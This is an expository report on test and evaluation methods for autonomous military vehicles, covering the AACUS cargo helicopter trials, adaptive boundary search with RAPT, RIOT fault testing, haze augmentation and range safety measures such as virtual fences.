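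Before the deployment, the Navy and Marines ran an assessment at Yuma, Arizona, in August 2011. According to NAVAIR's *Cargo UAS to deploy, keeping trucks off the road*, the assessment replicated a week of Afghan operations, with nearly identical temperatures, terrain and flight profiles, and the helicopter carried more than the required 6,000 pounds a day. The testers chose the right conditions, but one week is a short test, and even 29 flights without a failure would support a reliability of only 90 per cent.

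### Reasoning from one test point to its neighbours

The Department of Defense considers the coverage problem far harder for autonomous systems, though not unique to them. Armed forces have bought trucks, tyres and fighters that no team ever tested in every combination of conditions, so an experienced tester might find requiring complete coverage too strict.

Tate and Sparrow answer with the example of a car tyre. Nobody could test a tyre on every combination of surface, temperature, moisture and curve. But engineers know from physics which of these matter and how they affect grip, so design of experiments works well. Tate and Sparrow list four conditions under which it can make up for an enormous number of combinations:

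1. The testers know which factors are important.
2. There are not too many of them.
3. Performance changes smoothly between the tested points.
4. The testers know in advance where it is likely to change sharply.

The smoothness of a result limits the error between test points. Suppose the force on a helicopter's landing gear changes by at most 4 per cent for each degree of slope. If the team tests slopes of 0, 2 and 4 degrees, every slope between them is within one degree of a tested one, so the force there is within 4 per cent of a measured value. In general, if the result changes by at most *L* for each unit of some condition and the test points are *d* apart, the error is at most *Ld*/2. The engineer gets the value of *L* from physics.

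Engineers can calculate a guaranteed limit on how fast a neural network's output changes as its input changes, but for a large network the limit is usually so loose that it rules out almost nothing. A network could label a shrub correctly at noon and at four o'clock but mislabel it at two, when its shadow has a shape that was missing from the training data. The Department of Defense similarly says that machine-learned components may have no underlying physics model that consistently predicts their outputs. Tate and Sparrow conclude that design of experiments cannot characterise an autonomous system over its whole range, and that testers will need exploratory tools that search for problems and use each result to choose the next test.

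This answer is right about guarantees, but it overstates how secure conventional testing was. In April 2012 a crewed MV-22 Osprey, a Marine aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane, crashed in Morocco. Inside Defense reports that the pilots had turned to take off with a tailwind, to avoid endangering people in the landing zone. As they tilted the rotors forward, the centre of gravity moved forward too. Investigators mostly blamed the pilots, but they also found that the flight manual gave inadequate guidance for those circumstances. The laws of physics had not changed, but nobody had worked out and recorded what they implied for that combination of conditions.

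Learned and conventional software also differ less sharply than the tyre example suggests. A small change in input can abruptly change the output of conventional software too. For example, a rule that rejects any site with an object taller than 11 inches accepts a site with a 10-inch shrub and rejects one with a 12-inch shrub. But a tester can read the rule, find the threshold and test on both sides of it. Learned components often behave smoothly over most of their range, but testers can't assume this after a few runs. They can gather evidence for it by making many small changes to an input.

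The tyre argument shows that a few dozen well-chosen points won't be enough for a learned component unless something else supports the inference. It doesn't prove that an autonomous system is untestable, because testers can also use random sampling, which doesn't require smoothness. The team has to either run more trials to support the inference or accept a claim about average performance instead of one about each condition.

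### The Navy's autonomous Huey

In 2015 Scheidt and colleagues wrote that the Navy's autonomous cargo helicopter would need developmental and operational testing within three to five years. Flights from late 2017 provide unusually detailed evidence of how far success in one set of conditions carries over to another.

The Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS) is a kit of sensors and software for existing helicopters. The Office of Naval Research paid for it, and Aurora Flight Sciences built it and installed it in a UH-1 Huey. A laser scanner maps the ground in three dimensions, and the software picks a landing spot, approaches it and breaks off the approach if something gets in the way. According to the Office of Naval Research's *Special Delivery* (2017), a Marine with 15 minutes of training ordered deliveries from a tablet during the final demonstration in December 2017. The helicopter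 switched to another landing site when the Marine added a no-fly zone at the last moment.

Costello, Jewell and Xu (2020), in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, later examined only the landings from 21 flights, as if the Navy were deciding whether to certify the system. Their standard was the checklist that Navy and Marine helicopter pilots use before landing on unprepared ground. It covers size, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and engine power. The flights did not evaluate two of these six items, elevation and power. Elevation matters because a helicopter has less power to spare on high ground.

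Costello and colleagues treated six flights at Quantico, Virginia, as developmental testing. The test team placed cases about 18 inches across around the landing area and drove a golf cart into it during approaches. The contract required a clear circle with a radius of 10 metres and a further 10 metres between that circle and any obstacle. It also required a slope of less than 3 degrees, although a Huey can land on a slope of 6 degrees. The helicopter made 33 autonomous landings, against a pass mark of 25, and the software never broke a requirement in a way that forced the safety pilot to abort a landing. The test team had scripted the landings to demonstrate the requirements. If the landings had been random samples of use, the zero-failure formula would support a reliability of 89 per cent from 25 landings and 91 per cent from 33.

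At Quantico, the software chose some landing sites that met the requirements but were poor choices, because it stopped looking as soon as it found an acceptable spot. One was too close to a road and another was too close to people on the ground, and the safety pilot took over and landed elsewhere.

The other 15 flights took place in April and May 2018 at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the Californian desert, where Marines on exercise chose the landing zones. Aurora Flight Sciences' *AACUS makes first operational cargo delivery to US Marines* (2018) announced the delivery of 520 pounds of water, petrol, food and radio equipment. Costello and colleagues count 46 autonomous landings, though the rows of their table add up to 47. No landing was unsafe, but they judged the system "not effective or suitable" for the mission. The senior naval officers they consulted, whose job includes certifying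 pilots, all agreed.

Vegetation caused most of the trouble. Nobody had cleared the brush at Twentynine Palms, and on the first flight the software accepted only two of four landing zones. The safety pilot thought a crew could have landed the Huey with careful coordination. On a later flight, Marines needed water at a site with heavy foliage. The software could not find a place to land, so the pilot landed manually. A trained pilot would have known that the air from the rotor would blow tumbleweed and small shrubs aside.

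The required clearance made this worse than necessary. Suppose shrubs tall enough to count as obstacles grow at random, with an average of one per 500 square metres. The chance that a circle of radius *r* contains none is e^(−π*r*²/500). That is 8 per cent for the 20-metre radius the software required, and it would be 53 per cent for a 10-metre radius. The 20-metre requirement made almost no difference on the prepared ground at Quantico, but it could rule out most of the desert.

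On another flight, Marines marked the landing spot on a dirt runway with sandbags, as they would for any pilot. The software treated the sandbags as obstacles and went elsewhere, so the safety pilot had to take over for the helicopter to refuel. The contract was correct about sandbags as objects, but it did not allow for people using objects to send a message.

A count of successful landings omits these cases. The table records how many autonomous landings the helicopter made and how many the pilot aborted for safety, so a site that the software refused, or one where the pilot took over to reach a better spot, counts as neither. Forty-six safe landings support a claim of about 94 per cent safety for the landings that the software chose to make, but they don't show how many requests end in a delivery, which a commander waiting for water needs to know.

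The verdict has limits. AACUS was a technology demonstration not intended for service, and a smaller clearance or a better rule for vegetation might have solved much of the problem. One safety pilot flew all the flights, and his opinion of each site was the standard, so the data can't show how often two qualified pilots might disagree about a site full of bushes. However, Jewell worked for Aurora and had no obvious reason to be hard on the system.

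### The landing site, condition by condition

Aurora and the Office of Naval Research worried most about dust. A helicopter landing in a desert can raise a cloud that hides the ground, which pilots call brownout, and the engineers feared that the laser scanner would detect the dust as an obstacle. It did not, and on one flight the system landed in what the safety pilot considered full brownout. This is impressive because crews sometimes fail at the same task. As *Military.com* reported in *Osprey's Own Rotor Wash Led to Deadly Crash* (2015), dust raised by a crewed Osprey contributed to a crash in daylight and clear weather in Hawaii that killed two Marines.

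The other conditions at a landing site received very uneven attention:

| Condition | What the AACUS flights showed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | The safety pilot agreed with the software's judgement of slope on all 15 desert flights | Slopes of 3 to 6 degrees, which a Huey can use but the software refused |
| Wires | Costello and colleagues left power-line avoidance out of their evaluation | Whether the system sees wires reliably |
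| Vegetation | The software refused sites that a pilot would have used | Which plants give way and which do not |
| People and vehicles | The helicopter broke off its approach when a golf cart drove in | Someone who appears in the last few feet |
| Wind | Landings were safe but uneven in winds of 14 knots gusting to 19 | A change below 50 feet, where the software stopped updating its estimate |
| Load | A changing load may have made the skids touch down at different times | Heavy or badly balanced loads, since the system could not sense its centre of gravity |
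| Enemy action | The test matrices had no column for it | Jamming, gunfire and deliberate obstruction |

The condition missing from the wind row resembles the one the K-MAX failed to handle. Stronger tests in one row would not make up for an empty row elsewhere, so a single coverage percentage for the whole mission would be misleading. The landing trials provide no evidence for the Office of Naval Research's statement that the kit could detect and avoid telephone wires, though the statement may well be true.

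Enemy action is hard to sample because an enemy chooses conditions for their effect. The software examined an area with a radius of about 50 metres and refused any spot within 20 metres of an obstacle. An opponent who learned this clearance rule could stop deliveries by placing about ten boxes so that they ruled out the whole area. Random trials would almost never produce such a pattern.

### Conditions that nobody listed

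The Department of Defense warns that coverage becomes harder when testers define their input variables at too high or too low a level. Before the desert flights, a planner could have listed "obstacles" as a factor and believed that it covered sandbags. That entry would have been too broad, because it grouped crates, tumbleweeds and landing markers together. A list with a separate entry for every species of shrub would have been too detailed to be useful.

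*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) argues that engineers will have to vouch for autonomous systems before anyone has thought of many of the conditions those systems will face. Buyers of a robot that parks cars, for example, would reasonably ask whether it notices a child left on the back seat or a pet asleep under the car, and no list of parking manoeuvres would prompt those questions. The paper adds that many of the difficulties would remain even if engineers solved every open problem in machine learning. The AACUS failures support this claim, because a written height limit and a written clearance distance caused most of the refusals, and a fully readable program would have failed in the same places.

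Such gaps matter most for requirements that something must never happen. Tate and Sparrow compare a marksman, who can prove that he can hit a target by hitting it, with an infantryman, whom nobody asks to prove that he will never shoot a civilian. Nobody can prove that of an autonomous system either, so they expect officials to ask for reasonable confidence that catastrophic failures are extremely rare. If "extremely rare" means one mission in 100,000, the zero-failure formula requires about 300,000 missions without a catastrophic failure.

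Testers can at least estimate the chance that the next trial will bring a new kind of surprise. If a team flies 60 deliveries in varied conditions and logs everything that was not on the list, some surprises, such as tumbleweed, may recur, while six others occur only once. To get the Good–Turing estimate, the team divides the number of one-off surprises by the number of trials. The result is 6/60, or a 10 per cent chance that the next delivery will bring a new kind of surprise. If the figure is still 10 per cent after another hundred flights, the list is far from complete.

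Like the reliability formula, the estimate is limited because it applies only to future missions that resemble those already flown. It also depends on somebody noticing the surprise. The sandbags were recorded because a pilot aboard knew what they meant. Without him, the log would have shown a normal landing a short distance from the runway.

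## Searching for the conditions where a system fails

Tests spread evenly over an operating envelope mostly confirm what testers already expect. If an uncrewed boat has crossed calm, open water a hundred times, the next crossing adds very little information. Testers can instead use each result to choose the next test, concentrating on the conditions where the system's behaviour changes. The Department of Defense includes boundary testing, automated outlier search and adversarial testing among the methods in its 2025 guidebook. Such searches can show where a system fails and what triggers the failure, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it will fail in service.

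### A boundary in two dimensions

Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, begins with a vehicle that must reach a goal and then a recovery point. The tester varies only the *x* and *y* position of one five-sided obstacle, so every possible scenario is a point on a flat map. Each run ends in one of four performance modes: the vehicle reaches both destinations, only the goal, only the recovery point, or neither. These modes divide the map into regions, and the lines between regions are the performance boundaries. The term therefore covers any abrupt change of outcome, including from one kind of failure to another.

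*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes a simulated underwater vehicle that collides when an obstacle is at *x* = 0.80 and *y* = 0.84. When the obstacle is at *x* = 0.79, the vehicle has more room to manoeuvre and avoids the collision. It then estimates that going round another, larger obstacle would take too much fuel, so it gives up on the goal and heads for the recovery point. The vehicle doesn't complete its mission in either run, but its owner gets it back in the second.

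Two nearly identical runs that end differently are useful to an engineer because few things can explain the difference. They also show why testing only the harshest conditions can mislead. A strong current might make a vehicle turn back early and arrive safely, while a moderate one might let it continue until its battery is too low to return.

### How the Range Adversarial Planning Tool chooses a test

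Mullins and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to find such boundaries. The Test Resource Management Center paid for it. RAPT treats the vehicle's decision software as a black box and works as follows:

1. The tester chooses which parts of the scenario may vary, such as obstacle positions and starting battery, and sets a range for each.
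2. RAPT runs a first batch of random scenarios in a simulator, using the vehicle's own decision software.
3. It scores each run on things an outsider could observe, such as whether the vehicle reached its waypoints, hit anything and got home.
4. It fits a surrogate model, a cheap approximation that uses the finished runs to estimate which untried scenarios would be most informative.
5. It generates many new scenarios at random and simulates the ones the surrogate ranks highest. It then repeats the scoring, fitting and ranking until the budget runs out.
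6. It groups the runs by performance mode and looks for boundary pairs, which are runs in different modes that lie very close together.
7. Engineers choose a few of these pairs for live trials.

The most effective surrogate in Mullins's tests is simple. For each proposed scenario, it finds the nearest finished runs and calculates

*M* = *σ*^*g* × *d*^*v*

where *σ* measures how much the results of those runs vary and *d* is their average distance from the proposed scenario. The tester sets *g* and *v* to favour either disagreement or distance. When the results are categories such as success and failure, Mullins replaces *σ* with the share of pairs of neighbours whose outcomes differ.

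Suppose RAPT compares three proposed scenarios using four neighbours each, with *g* and *v* both set to 1:

| Scenario | Outcomes of the four nearest runs | Share of pairs that differ | Average distance | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 successes | 0 of 6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 2 successes, 2 failures | 4 of 6 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| C | 3 successes, 1 failure | 3 of 6 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

RAPT would run scenario C. Scenario B is probably closer to a boundary, but the team already has several runs around it. Scenario A is in the least explored area but scores zero because the four runs nearest to it all succeeded. If a small patch of failures lay between those runs, this formula would give RAPT no reason to look there. This is a good reason to reserve part of the budget for searching the whole space. Mullins allocated 30,000 of 150,000 simulations to such a search before a set of live trials in 2017.

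### From two variables to eighteen

Mullins first tried the method on invented mathematical functions whose boundaries he already knew. With two variables, the neighbour-based search covered the boundaries in under 1,000 samples. With three variables, it needed more than 10,000 samples to cover 90 per cent of the boundaries, by which point the other methods had covered only about half as much.

Variables that don't affect the outcome also make the search less effective, because they make similar scenarios look far apart. When Mullins added up to ten of them, the share of samples close to a boundary dropped by about 90 per cent. He then estimated how much each variable mattered and shrank the distances along the unimportant ones. With this correction, the drop was only about 15 per cent.

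A more realistic case had 18 variables, which Mullins chose with advice from test engineers at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington. A simulated underwater vehicle had to follow waypoints, survey three areas, transmit data within a time window and return home, while avoiding obstacles and a no-go area. The designers gave it poor decision-making so that all four performance modes would occur often enough to study. Mullins submitted a million scenarios for an evenly spread design and another million for the adaptive search, and got at least 850,000 valid runs from each.

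The adaptive search brought the samples only about 10 per cent closer to a boundary on average, but 18 variables make a space so large that a regular grid of 850,000 points would have just over two settings of each variable. The search was more useful for finding unusual cases. It took 20 per cent fewer samples on the most common type of boundary and at least 50 per cent more on the others.

In one boundary pair, the vehicle followed the same path in both runs until it reached a long obstacle, which it got round in only one of them. The vehicle used potential-field navigation, which steers as if the goal attracted the vehicle and obstacles repelled it. Such a vehicle can get stuck where the two effects cancel out. Engineers have long known about this weakness, but the pair showed which arrangement of obstacles triggered it.

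With 18 variables, even the closest pair usually differs in many of them, so the cause is less obvious than in the two-variable example. RAPT displays an estimate of how much each variable matters. An engineer could also start with the successful run and change its values to the failed run's a few at a time, much as delta debugging removes parts of a test.

### When one scenario has several endings

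The early versions of RAPT assumed that a scenario would end the same way every time it was run, but in many simulators it doesn't. In *SUAVE* (2023), a test system for underwater vehicles, no two simulated runs are exactly alike. Runs with real vehicles vary too, so Mullins and colleagues added random currents and navigation drift to their simulation and ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each.

In three runs of the same scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely in the first, stayed safe but missed part of the mission in the second, and finished the mission but broke a safety rule in the third. Its path hardly changed between runs. Its estimate of its own position was slightly wrong, by a different amount each time, and its planning software made no allowance for the error.

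Random variation of this kind turns a boundary from a line into a band, and in the middle of the band either result is equally likely. As the variation grows, the bands widen until they cover the whole space. Every scenario then looks like a boundary case, and the adaptive search does no better than one that spreads its tests evenly.

Mullins and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping runs by measured distances instead of pass-or-fail scores. Suppose a vehicle passes 2 metres outside a no-go area in one run and 3 metres inside it in the next. One run passes and the other fails, but the paths are only 5 metres apart. By contrast, if the vehicle abandons a waypoint, its closest distance to that waypoint may change by hundreds of metres. Boundaries based on distances to the waypoint and the recovery point stayed in place as the drift increased, even when the vehicle consistently missed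 its targets. Engineers can therefore distinguish a vehicle's poor navigation from a change in its decisions. They still have to choose which distances to measure, and a poor choice can hide the behaviour they are looking for.

### Starting from a fault inside the software

A search at mission level may never send a module the unusual value that breaks it. Robustness Inside Out Testing (RIOT), a method developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, starts with the module and works outwards.

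Consider a hypothetical ground robot with a speed limit of 20 miles per hour. A safety module applies the brakes whenever the recorded speed is greater than 20, and the software records speeds in reverse as negative numbers. RIOT would examine the robot in four steps:

1. Robustness testing sends the module awkward values, such as −1, enormous numbers and entries that aren't numbers at all. At −25 the module does nothing, because −25 is less than 20.
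2. Generalisation tries more values to find the rule behind the failure. The module misses every speed below −20.
3. Permeability analysis changes inputs to the whole robot, such as its destination, to see which of them affect the speed that reaches the module.
4. Activation searches those inputs for a combination that satisfies the rule. The result might be a destination a long way behind the robot, on a track too narrow for it to turn round.

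The engineer now has a journey on which the robot breaks its speed limit. The repair is to ignore the sign of the speed when comparing it with the limit.

Katz, Zizyte and colleagues demonstrate the method in *Robustness Inside Out Testing* on the software of the Husky, a wheeled robot. They altered a recording of a few thousand messages until the module that moves the robot crashed. They then used delta debugging to reduce the recording to a single message, an update to the robot's map. The module crashed whenever the product of two numbers in that message was negative or very large. Working outwards, they found they could cause the crash by sending the robot to a destination in a narrow strip along the lower edge of the map.

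Those destinations were ordinary, valid positions, so a tester trying only strange values would have missed them. Katz and colleagues estimate that random testing would need about 60,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of hitting the strip. That implies a chance of about one in 26,000 per attempt.

The Husky's software normally ignores map updates of this kind, so nobody can trigger the fault from outside. To demonstrate it, Katz and colleagues made a small change to the code so that the robot would use the updates. Their result is good evidence that the method works, but not that robots in use had a dangerous fault. It also shows why engineers should be careful about dismissing a fault because no external input can reach it, since a routine software update could make it reachable.

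RIOT needs access to the messages inside a system, which a supplier may refuse to give. It also looks only for crashes and violations of written rules. It would have reported no problem when the Navy's autonomous Huey would not land among tumbleweeds, because the software was following its rules.

### Adding haze to a photograph

Random changes to a camera image mostly produce pictures that no camera would ever take. Testers get more useful results by changing images according to the physics of light. To add haze, they can recalculate the brightness of each pixel:

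*H* = *I* · *a* + *c*(1 − *a*), with *a* = e^(−*bz*)

*I* is the original brightness, *c* the brightness of the haze, *z* the distance to the object in that pixel and *b* the thickness of the haze. The value *a* is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. Visibility is 3.912/*b*, the distance at which *a* falls to 2 per cent.

Suppose visibility is 400 metres and a person stands 50 metres away. Then *b* = 3.912/400 = 0.00978 per metre, *bz* = 0.489 and *a* is about 0.61. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, let the person's coat be 40, the wall just behind it 100 and the haze 200. The coat becomes 102 and the wall 139. The difference between them shrinks from 60 to 37, the original difference multiplied by *a*.

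The haze calculation needs a distance for every pixel, usually from a second camera or a laser scanner, because fading the whole picture equally would leave distant objects much too clear. The tester can reuse the original labels, since adding haze doesn't change where people are in the image. If someone has drawn a box around a pedestrian, the tester can add thicker and thicker haze and record when the software stops finding the pedestrian. Repeating this over many images shows how the share of pedestrians found falls as visibility drops.

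The formula also predicts the shape of a performance boundary. If a simple detector needed a brightness difference of at least 20 to detect the coat, it would fail once *a* dropped below one third. That happens at a distance of 0.28 times the visibility, or 112 metres when visibility is 400 metres. A neural network is unlikely to have such a clear-cut limit, so an engineer would look for images in which it fails at much shorter distances.

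Artificial haze can make a test too easy, because it fades the camera's random noise along with everything else in the photograph. Real haze doesn't fade this noise, so if the noise is about 5 brightness levels, the difference of 37 would be about seven times the noise. With artificial haze, the difference stays at 12 times the noise, as it was on the clear day. The tester can add noise to make up for this, but the formula also leaves out headlight glare and water on the lens. A few photographs taken in real fog are the best check on all of these.

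### Searching from the middle of a run

Some failures depend on a long sequence of events, and a search that restarts every run from the beginning wastes much of its time repeating the early events. A rapidly exploring random tree avoids this. The simulator saves a run partway through, tries several continuations, saves those and branches again. The method comes from robot path planning, where the branches are possible movements rather than partly finished runs.

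*Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* reports that every path planner tested had collisions while overtaking, and that tree search found several times more crashes than random search. For some planners, tree search found tens to hundreds of times more crashes in the second half of the track, probably because random runs less often reached that half in a state that could lead to one.

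*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to cars that respond to a whole simulated scene. The method treats the car and its surroundings as one system and plans a path for that system towards a failure. In simulations of an obstacle-avoiding car controlled by a neural network, it performed better than the alternatives tested. It can use an engineer's knowledge of what is likely to go wrong, but doesn't require it.

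### Found failures are not a failure rate

When Huai and colleagues tried automatic test generators on Apollo, the car collided in 10.7 per cent of the scenarios. The generators were built to find scenarios where the car fails, so the figure does not estimate how often Apollo would crash on the road. Better generators would have produced a higher figure with the same car.

To estimate a system's overall failure rate, testers need to know the share of missions in which each condition occurs. They multiply that share by the failure rate in that condition and add up the results. Suppose an underwater vehicle fails on 40 per cent of missions in strong cross-currents and on 1 per cent of other missions. If a search spends 90 per cent of its runs in cross-currents, the vehicle will fail in about 36 per cent of all runs. If only 2 per cent of real missions meet such currents, the overall failure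 rate is about 1.8 per cent. If the navy sends the vehicle to a strait where 30 per cent of missions meet them, the rate rises to 12.7 per cent.

Even the figure of 40 per cent has to come from a fair sample of missions in cross-currents, but a boundary search deliberately picks the awkward ones. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how likely the search was to pick each scenario. RAPT takes the highest-ranked scenarios, which doesn't give those probabilities directly. A team that wants a failure rate is better off running a separate random sample and applying the zero-failure formula or its equivalent.

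Often the team doesn't need a rate. One confirmed collision with a cheap repair is reason enough to make the repair.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret than one that finds some. If a failure occurs only when each of six variables falls within a particular tenth of its range, the failure conditions fill one millionth of the space, and 850,000 random runs would have a 43 per cent chance of missing them. An adaptive search does better only if the results of neighbouring runs help guide it towards the failure. Elimelech and colleagues note that failures are especially hard to find when the controller is well trained, so a search may find nothing because the controller is good or because the search is poor. One way to tell is to plant faults in the software and count how many the search finds, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

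### Checking the simulator in the water

The results of a simulated search also depend on the simulator. A sonar model that is too pessimistic can produce collisions that would never happen at sea, and the search can miss real ones if the simulator leaves out a current. MazraehKhatiri (2026) describes this gap between simulation and reality as a primary obstacle to ensuring that autonomous robots are safe. Running a suspicious scenario in a second simulator helps, but Mullins points out that connecting the vehicle's software to another simulator doubles the work. He also trained neural networks to imitate that software so that simulations could run faster than real time, but a failure found this way has to be tested again with the original software.

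The best check is a live trial, and Mullins's team ran one at Keyport from 14 to 17 November 2017. The team had completed about 123,000 simulations but had permission for only 24 runs in the water. It chose ten scenarios, in five boundary pairs, partly because the behaviour in them seemed easy to reproduce.

Before the trial, the team simulated another 2,000 small variations of each chosen scenario. Most of the scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the first search had indicated. Three of the five pairs were also close to boundaries that the first search had missed, despite its size.

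On the water, the tidal data in the simulator had almost no relationship to the actual currents. The vehicle's speed was also different from the simulated speed, although Mullins describes it as faster in one place and slower in others. The results varied accordingly:

| Change in behaviour that the pair should show | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| Entering or avoiding a no-go area near the first waypoint | As simulated |
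| Attempting or abandoning the second waypoint | As simulated, but the vehicle took a different route afterwards |
| Finishing the survey or leaving early to transmit | Appeared after the team changed the transmission windows |
| Resuming the survey after transmitting or going home | Appeared after the team reduced the starting battery, but the vehicle went home earlier than predicted |
| Having enough fuel to finish, or not, after transmitting first | As simulated, with one run of each scenario because of bad weather |

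The currents and speed had moved some boundaries without removing them. Suppose a simulated vehicle resumes its survey if it starts with at least 30 per cent battery, so the tester chooses runs at 29 and 31 per cent. If helpful currents lower the real threshold to 27 per cent, the vehicle will resume the survey in both runs. The tester has to start a run at about 26 per cent to see the vehicle behave differently.

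Mullins concludes that the team had predicted the behaviour in every scenario, either in the first search or in the follow-up simulations. This is fair for the kinds of behaviour, but the trial is weaker evidence of where the boundaries lie, because a team that keeps adjusting a scenario until the behaviour changes will usually find a boundary somewhere. The trial was also poorly suited to finding failures that had not appeared in simulation, because all ten scenarios were close to known boundaries and none tested the areas where the system had only succeeded in simulation.

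A live trial to validate a simulator should include some of those apparently safe scenarios, and the team should write down the expected path and an acceptable error before each run. If the first day's results lead the engineers to correct the simulated tides or speed, they should test the corrected simulator against runs from another day. A small trial can still support only a modest claim. If the team drew 12 scenarios at random from the supposedly safe area and the vehicle succeeded in all of them, the team could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it would succeed in at least 78 per cent of that area.

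## Testing safely before a system is known to be safe

A team can use a search in simulation to find the scenarios most likely to end in a crash. It then has to run a few of them with a real vehicle to check the result. On a military range, that requires the approval of a range safety officer, who can also stop a trial. The officer is responsible only for test safety. Other officials judge system safety before the vehicle enters service.

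A system can be unsafe but still safe to test, or the reverse. For example, a drone that flies into every building in its path can be tested safely over an empty desert, but a missile that works exactly as its designers intended is still dangerous to test beside a town.

The officer wants evidence that an autonomous system will behave safely before approving a live test, but some of that evidence can come only from live tests. The Department of Defense accepts that testing may often have to start before anyone fully understands the hazards.

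A range can safely test a system that isn't yet known to be safe if the range's safety doesn't depend on how the system behaves. In still air, a drone that flies at 30 metres per second and has ten minutes of battery power cannot get more than 18 kilometres away, whatever its software does. If nobody is within 18 kilometres, the officer can approve the flight without knowing anything about the software. But a circle of that radius covers more than 1,000 square kilometres, and few ranges can clear so much ground for one small drone. Testers therefore need ways to get similar protection in less space.

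### How a range normally controls risk

Suppose a team wants to fly a conventional uncrewed aircraft along a programmed route. The range controls the risk in five steps:

1. Engineers predict the aircraft's path and work out how far it could stray if, say, a rudder jammed.
2. The range clears people from the hazard area, the ground on which the aircraft or its debris might fall.
3. A safety crew follows the aircraft on a display and compares its position with the predicted path.
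4. If the aircraft crosses a limit line, the safety officer sends a termination command by radio. This might stop the engine, so that the aircraft comes down inside the hazard area.
5. The team begins with easy flights and uses each result to decide whether the next is safe.

Engineers can express the remaining risk as an expected number of casualties:

*E* = *p* × *A* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the aircraft crashes outside the cleared area, *A* is the area in which the crash would injure anyone present, and *D* is the number of people per unit of area. With *p* = 0.01, *A* = 20 square metres and 50 people per square kilometre, *E* is 0.00001, or one casualty per 100,000 flights.

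For a familiar aircraft, *p* comes from its record of failures. A new autonomous aircraft has no such record, and under the zero-failure formula it would need 299 flights without a failure to support a value below 0.01. The officer has to approve those flights before their results are available. If the officer assumes the worst and sets *p* to 1, the estimate rises to one casualty per 1,000 flights.

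When the aircraft replans its own route, the first step fails because engineers cannot predict the path. The third step is also harder, because without a predicted path for comparison, the safety crew cannot tell whether a turn towards the limit line is a detour round an obstacle or the start of a malfunction. The gradual build-up also gives less warning that a performance boundary is near.

The fourth step does not work if the radio link is lost. Engineers can program a conventional aircraft to end its own flight after a few seconds without a signal. But if an aircraft is meant to operate without a link, the team needs to test it without one, and this rule makes that test impossible.

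### Cheaper vehicles and simulated obstacles

Testers can reduce the harm by putting the decision software in a surrogate, a smaller or better-understood vehicle that stands in for the real one. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California with the Lynx, a hand-launched aircraft. The Lynx resembles a smaller RQ-20 Puma, which the military uses, and costs a small fraction as much.

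A surrogate aircraft can be much less dangerous than the real one. A 5-kilogram aircraft at 15 metres per second has about 560 joules of kinetic energy, while a 5-tonne aircraft at 100 metres per second has 25 million joules, some 44,000 times as much. However, the large aircraft turns and slows down differently, so a decision that leaves the surrogate plenty of room might leave the real aircraft too little. Tests with the surrogate are therefore better evidence about the logic of the decisions than about their timing.

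Another kind of surrogate carries a safety pilot, like the fighter that stood in for an uncrewed receiver in NASA's refuelling flights. The pilot protects the aircraft but can't ensure that the system performs as it did in earlier tests. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recalls that DARPA's dogfighting software easily beat a human pilot in simulation. In a real aircraft, with a test pilot aboard who could disable it, the software did not perform as it had in the simulator.

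Testers can also replace whatever the vehicle might hit with simulated objects. In TACE, the Johns Hopkins system for safe testing of autonomy in complex interactive environments, a ground station generates simulated aircraft and vehicles. It filters out those too far away to detect and sends the rest to the test aircraft by radio. An onboard program, the Stimulator, calculates the sensor readings they would produce and passes these to the decision software. If the aircraft fails to avoid a simulated helicopter, the team can record a collision without losing the aircraft.

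Feeding simulated data to a real aircraft tests its decisions but not its sensors, since the data never pass through a real camera or radar. It also adds a hazard, because the aircraft may swerve to avoid a simulated helicopter and hit a real one. Scheidt and colleagues show a flight in which the test aircraft kept clear of real vehicles while interacting with a simulated one.

### Virtual fences and stopping distance

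A virtual fence is a boundary stored in software as coordinates. When the vehicle's measured position reaches the fence, a program stops the vehicle or turns it back. The fence therefore has to lie inside the true limit of the test area by at least the vehicle's stopping distance.

Suppose a ground vehicle drives straight at the limit at speed *v*. For a delay *t* it carries on at full speed and covers *vt*. It then brakes at a constant rate *a*. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2 and it takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, so it covers another *v*²/2*a*. The total is

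*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 1.5 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 130 metres to stop, covering 30 metres during the delay and 100 while braking. The delay might consist of up to a second between position readings, 0.1 seconds for the calculation and 0.4 seconds for the brakes to act. If the position can be wrong by 5 metres, the fence has to be another 5 metres further in.

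The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a fast vehicle soon runs out of room. The last column shows how much of a test area one kilometre square remains inside the fence:

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total | Area inside the fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 25 m | 40 m | 85% |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 100 m | 130 m | 55% |
| 30 m/s | 45 m | 225 m | 270 m | 21% |

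A program that recalculates the distance from the current speed can let a slow vehicle closer to the edge. Two vehicles heading straight for each other at 20 metres per second each need at least 260 metres between them when they start to react. If a person has to notice the danger and takes five seconds longer than the software would, the vehicles need another 200 metres.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it needs room to turn. At 20 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, its turning radius is about 71 metres. With the same delay, an aircraft flying straight at the limit needs about 100 metres to turn away in still air. With a wind of 10 metres per second blowing towards the limit, it needs about 180 metres, so a fence that works in calm air may be too close to the limit when the wind picks up.

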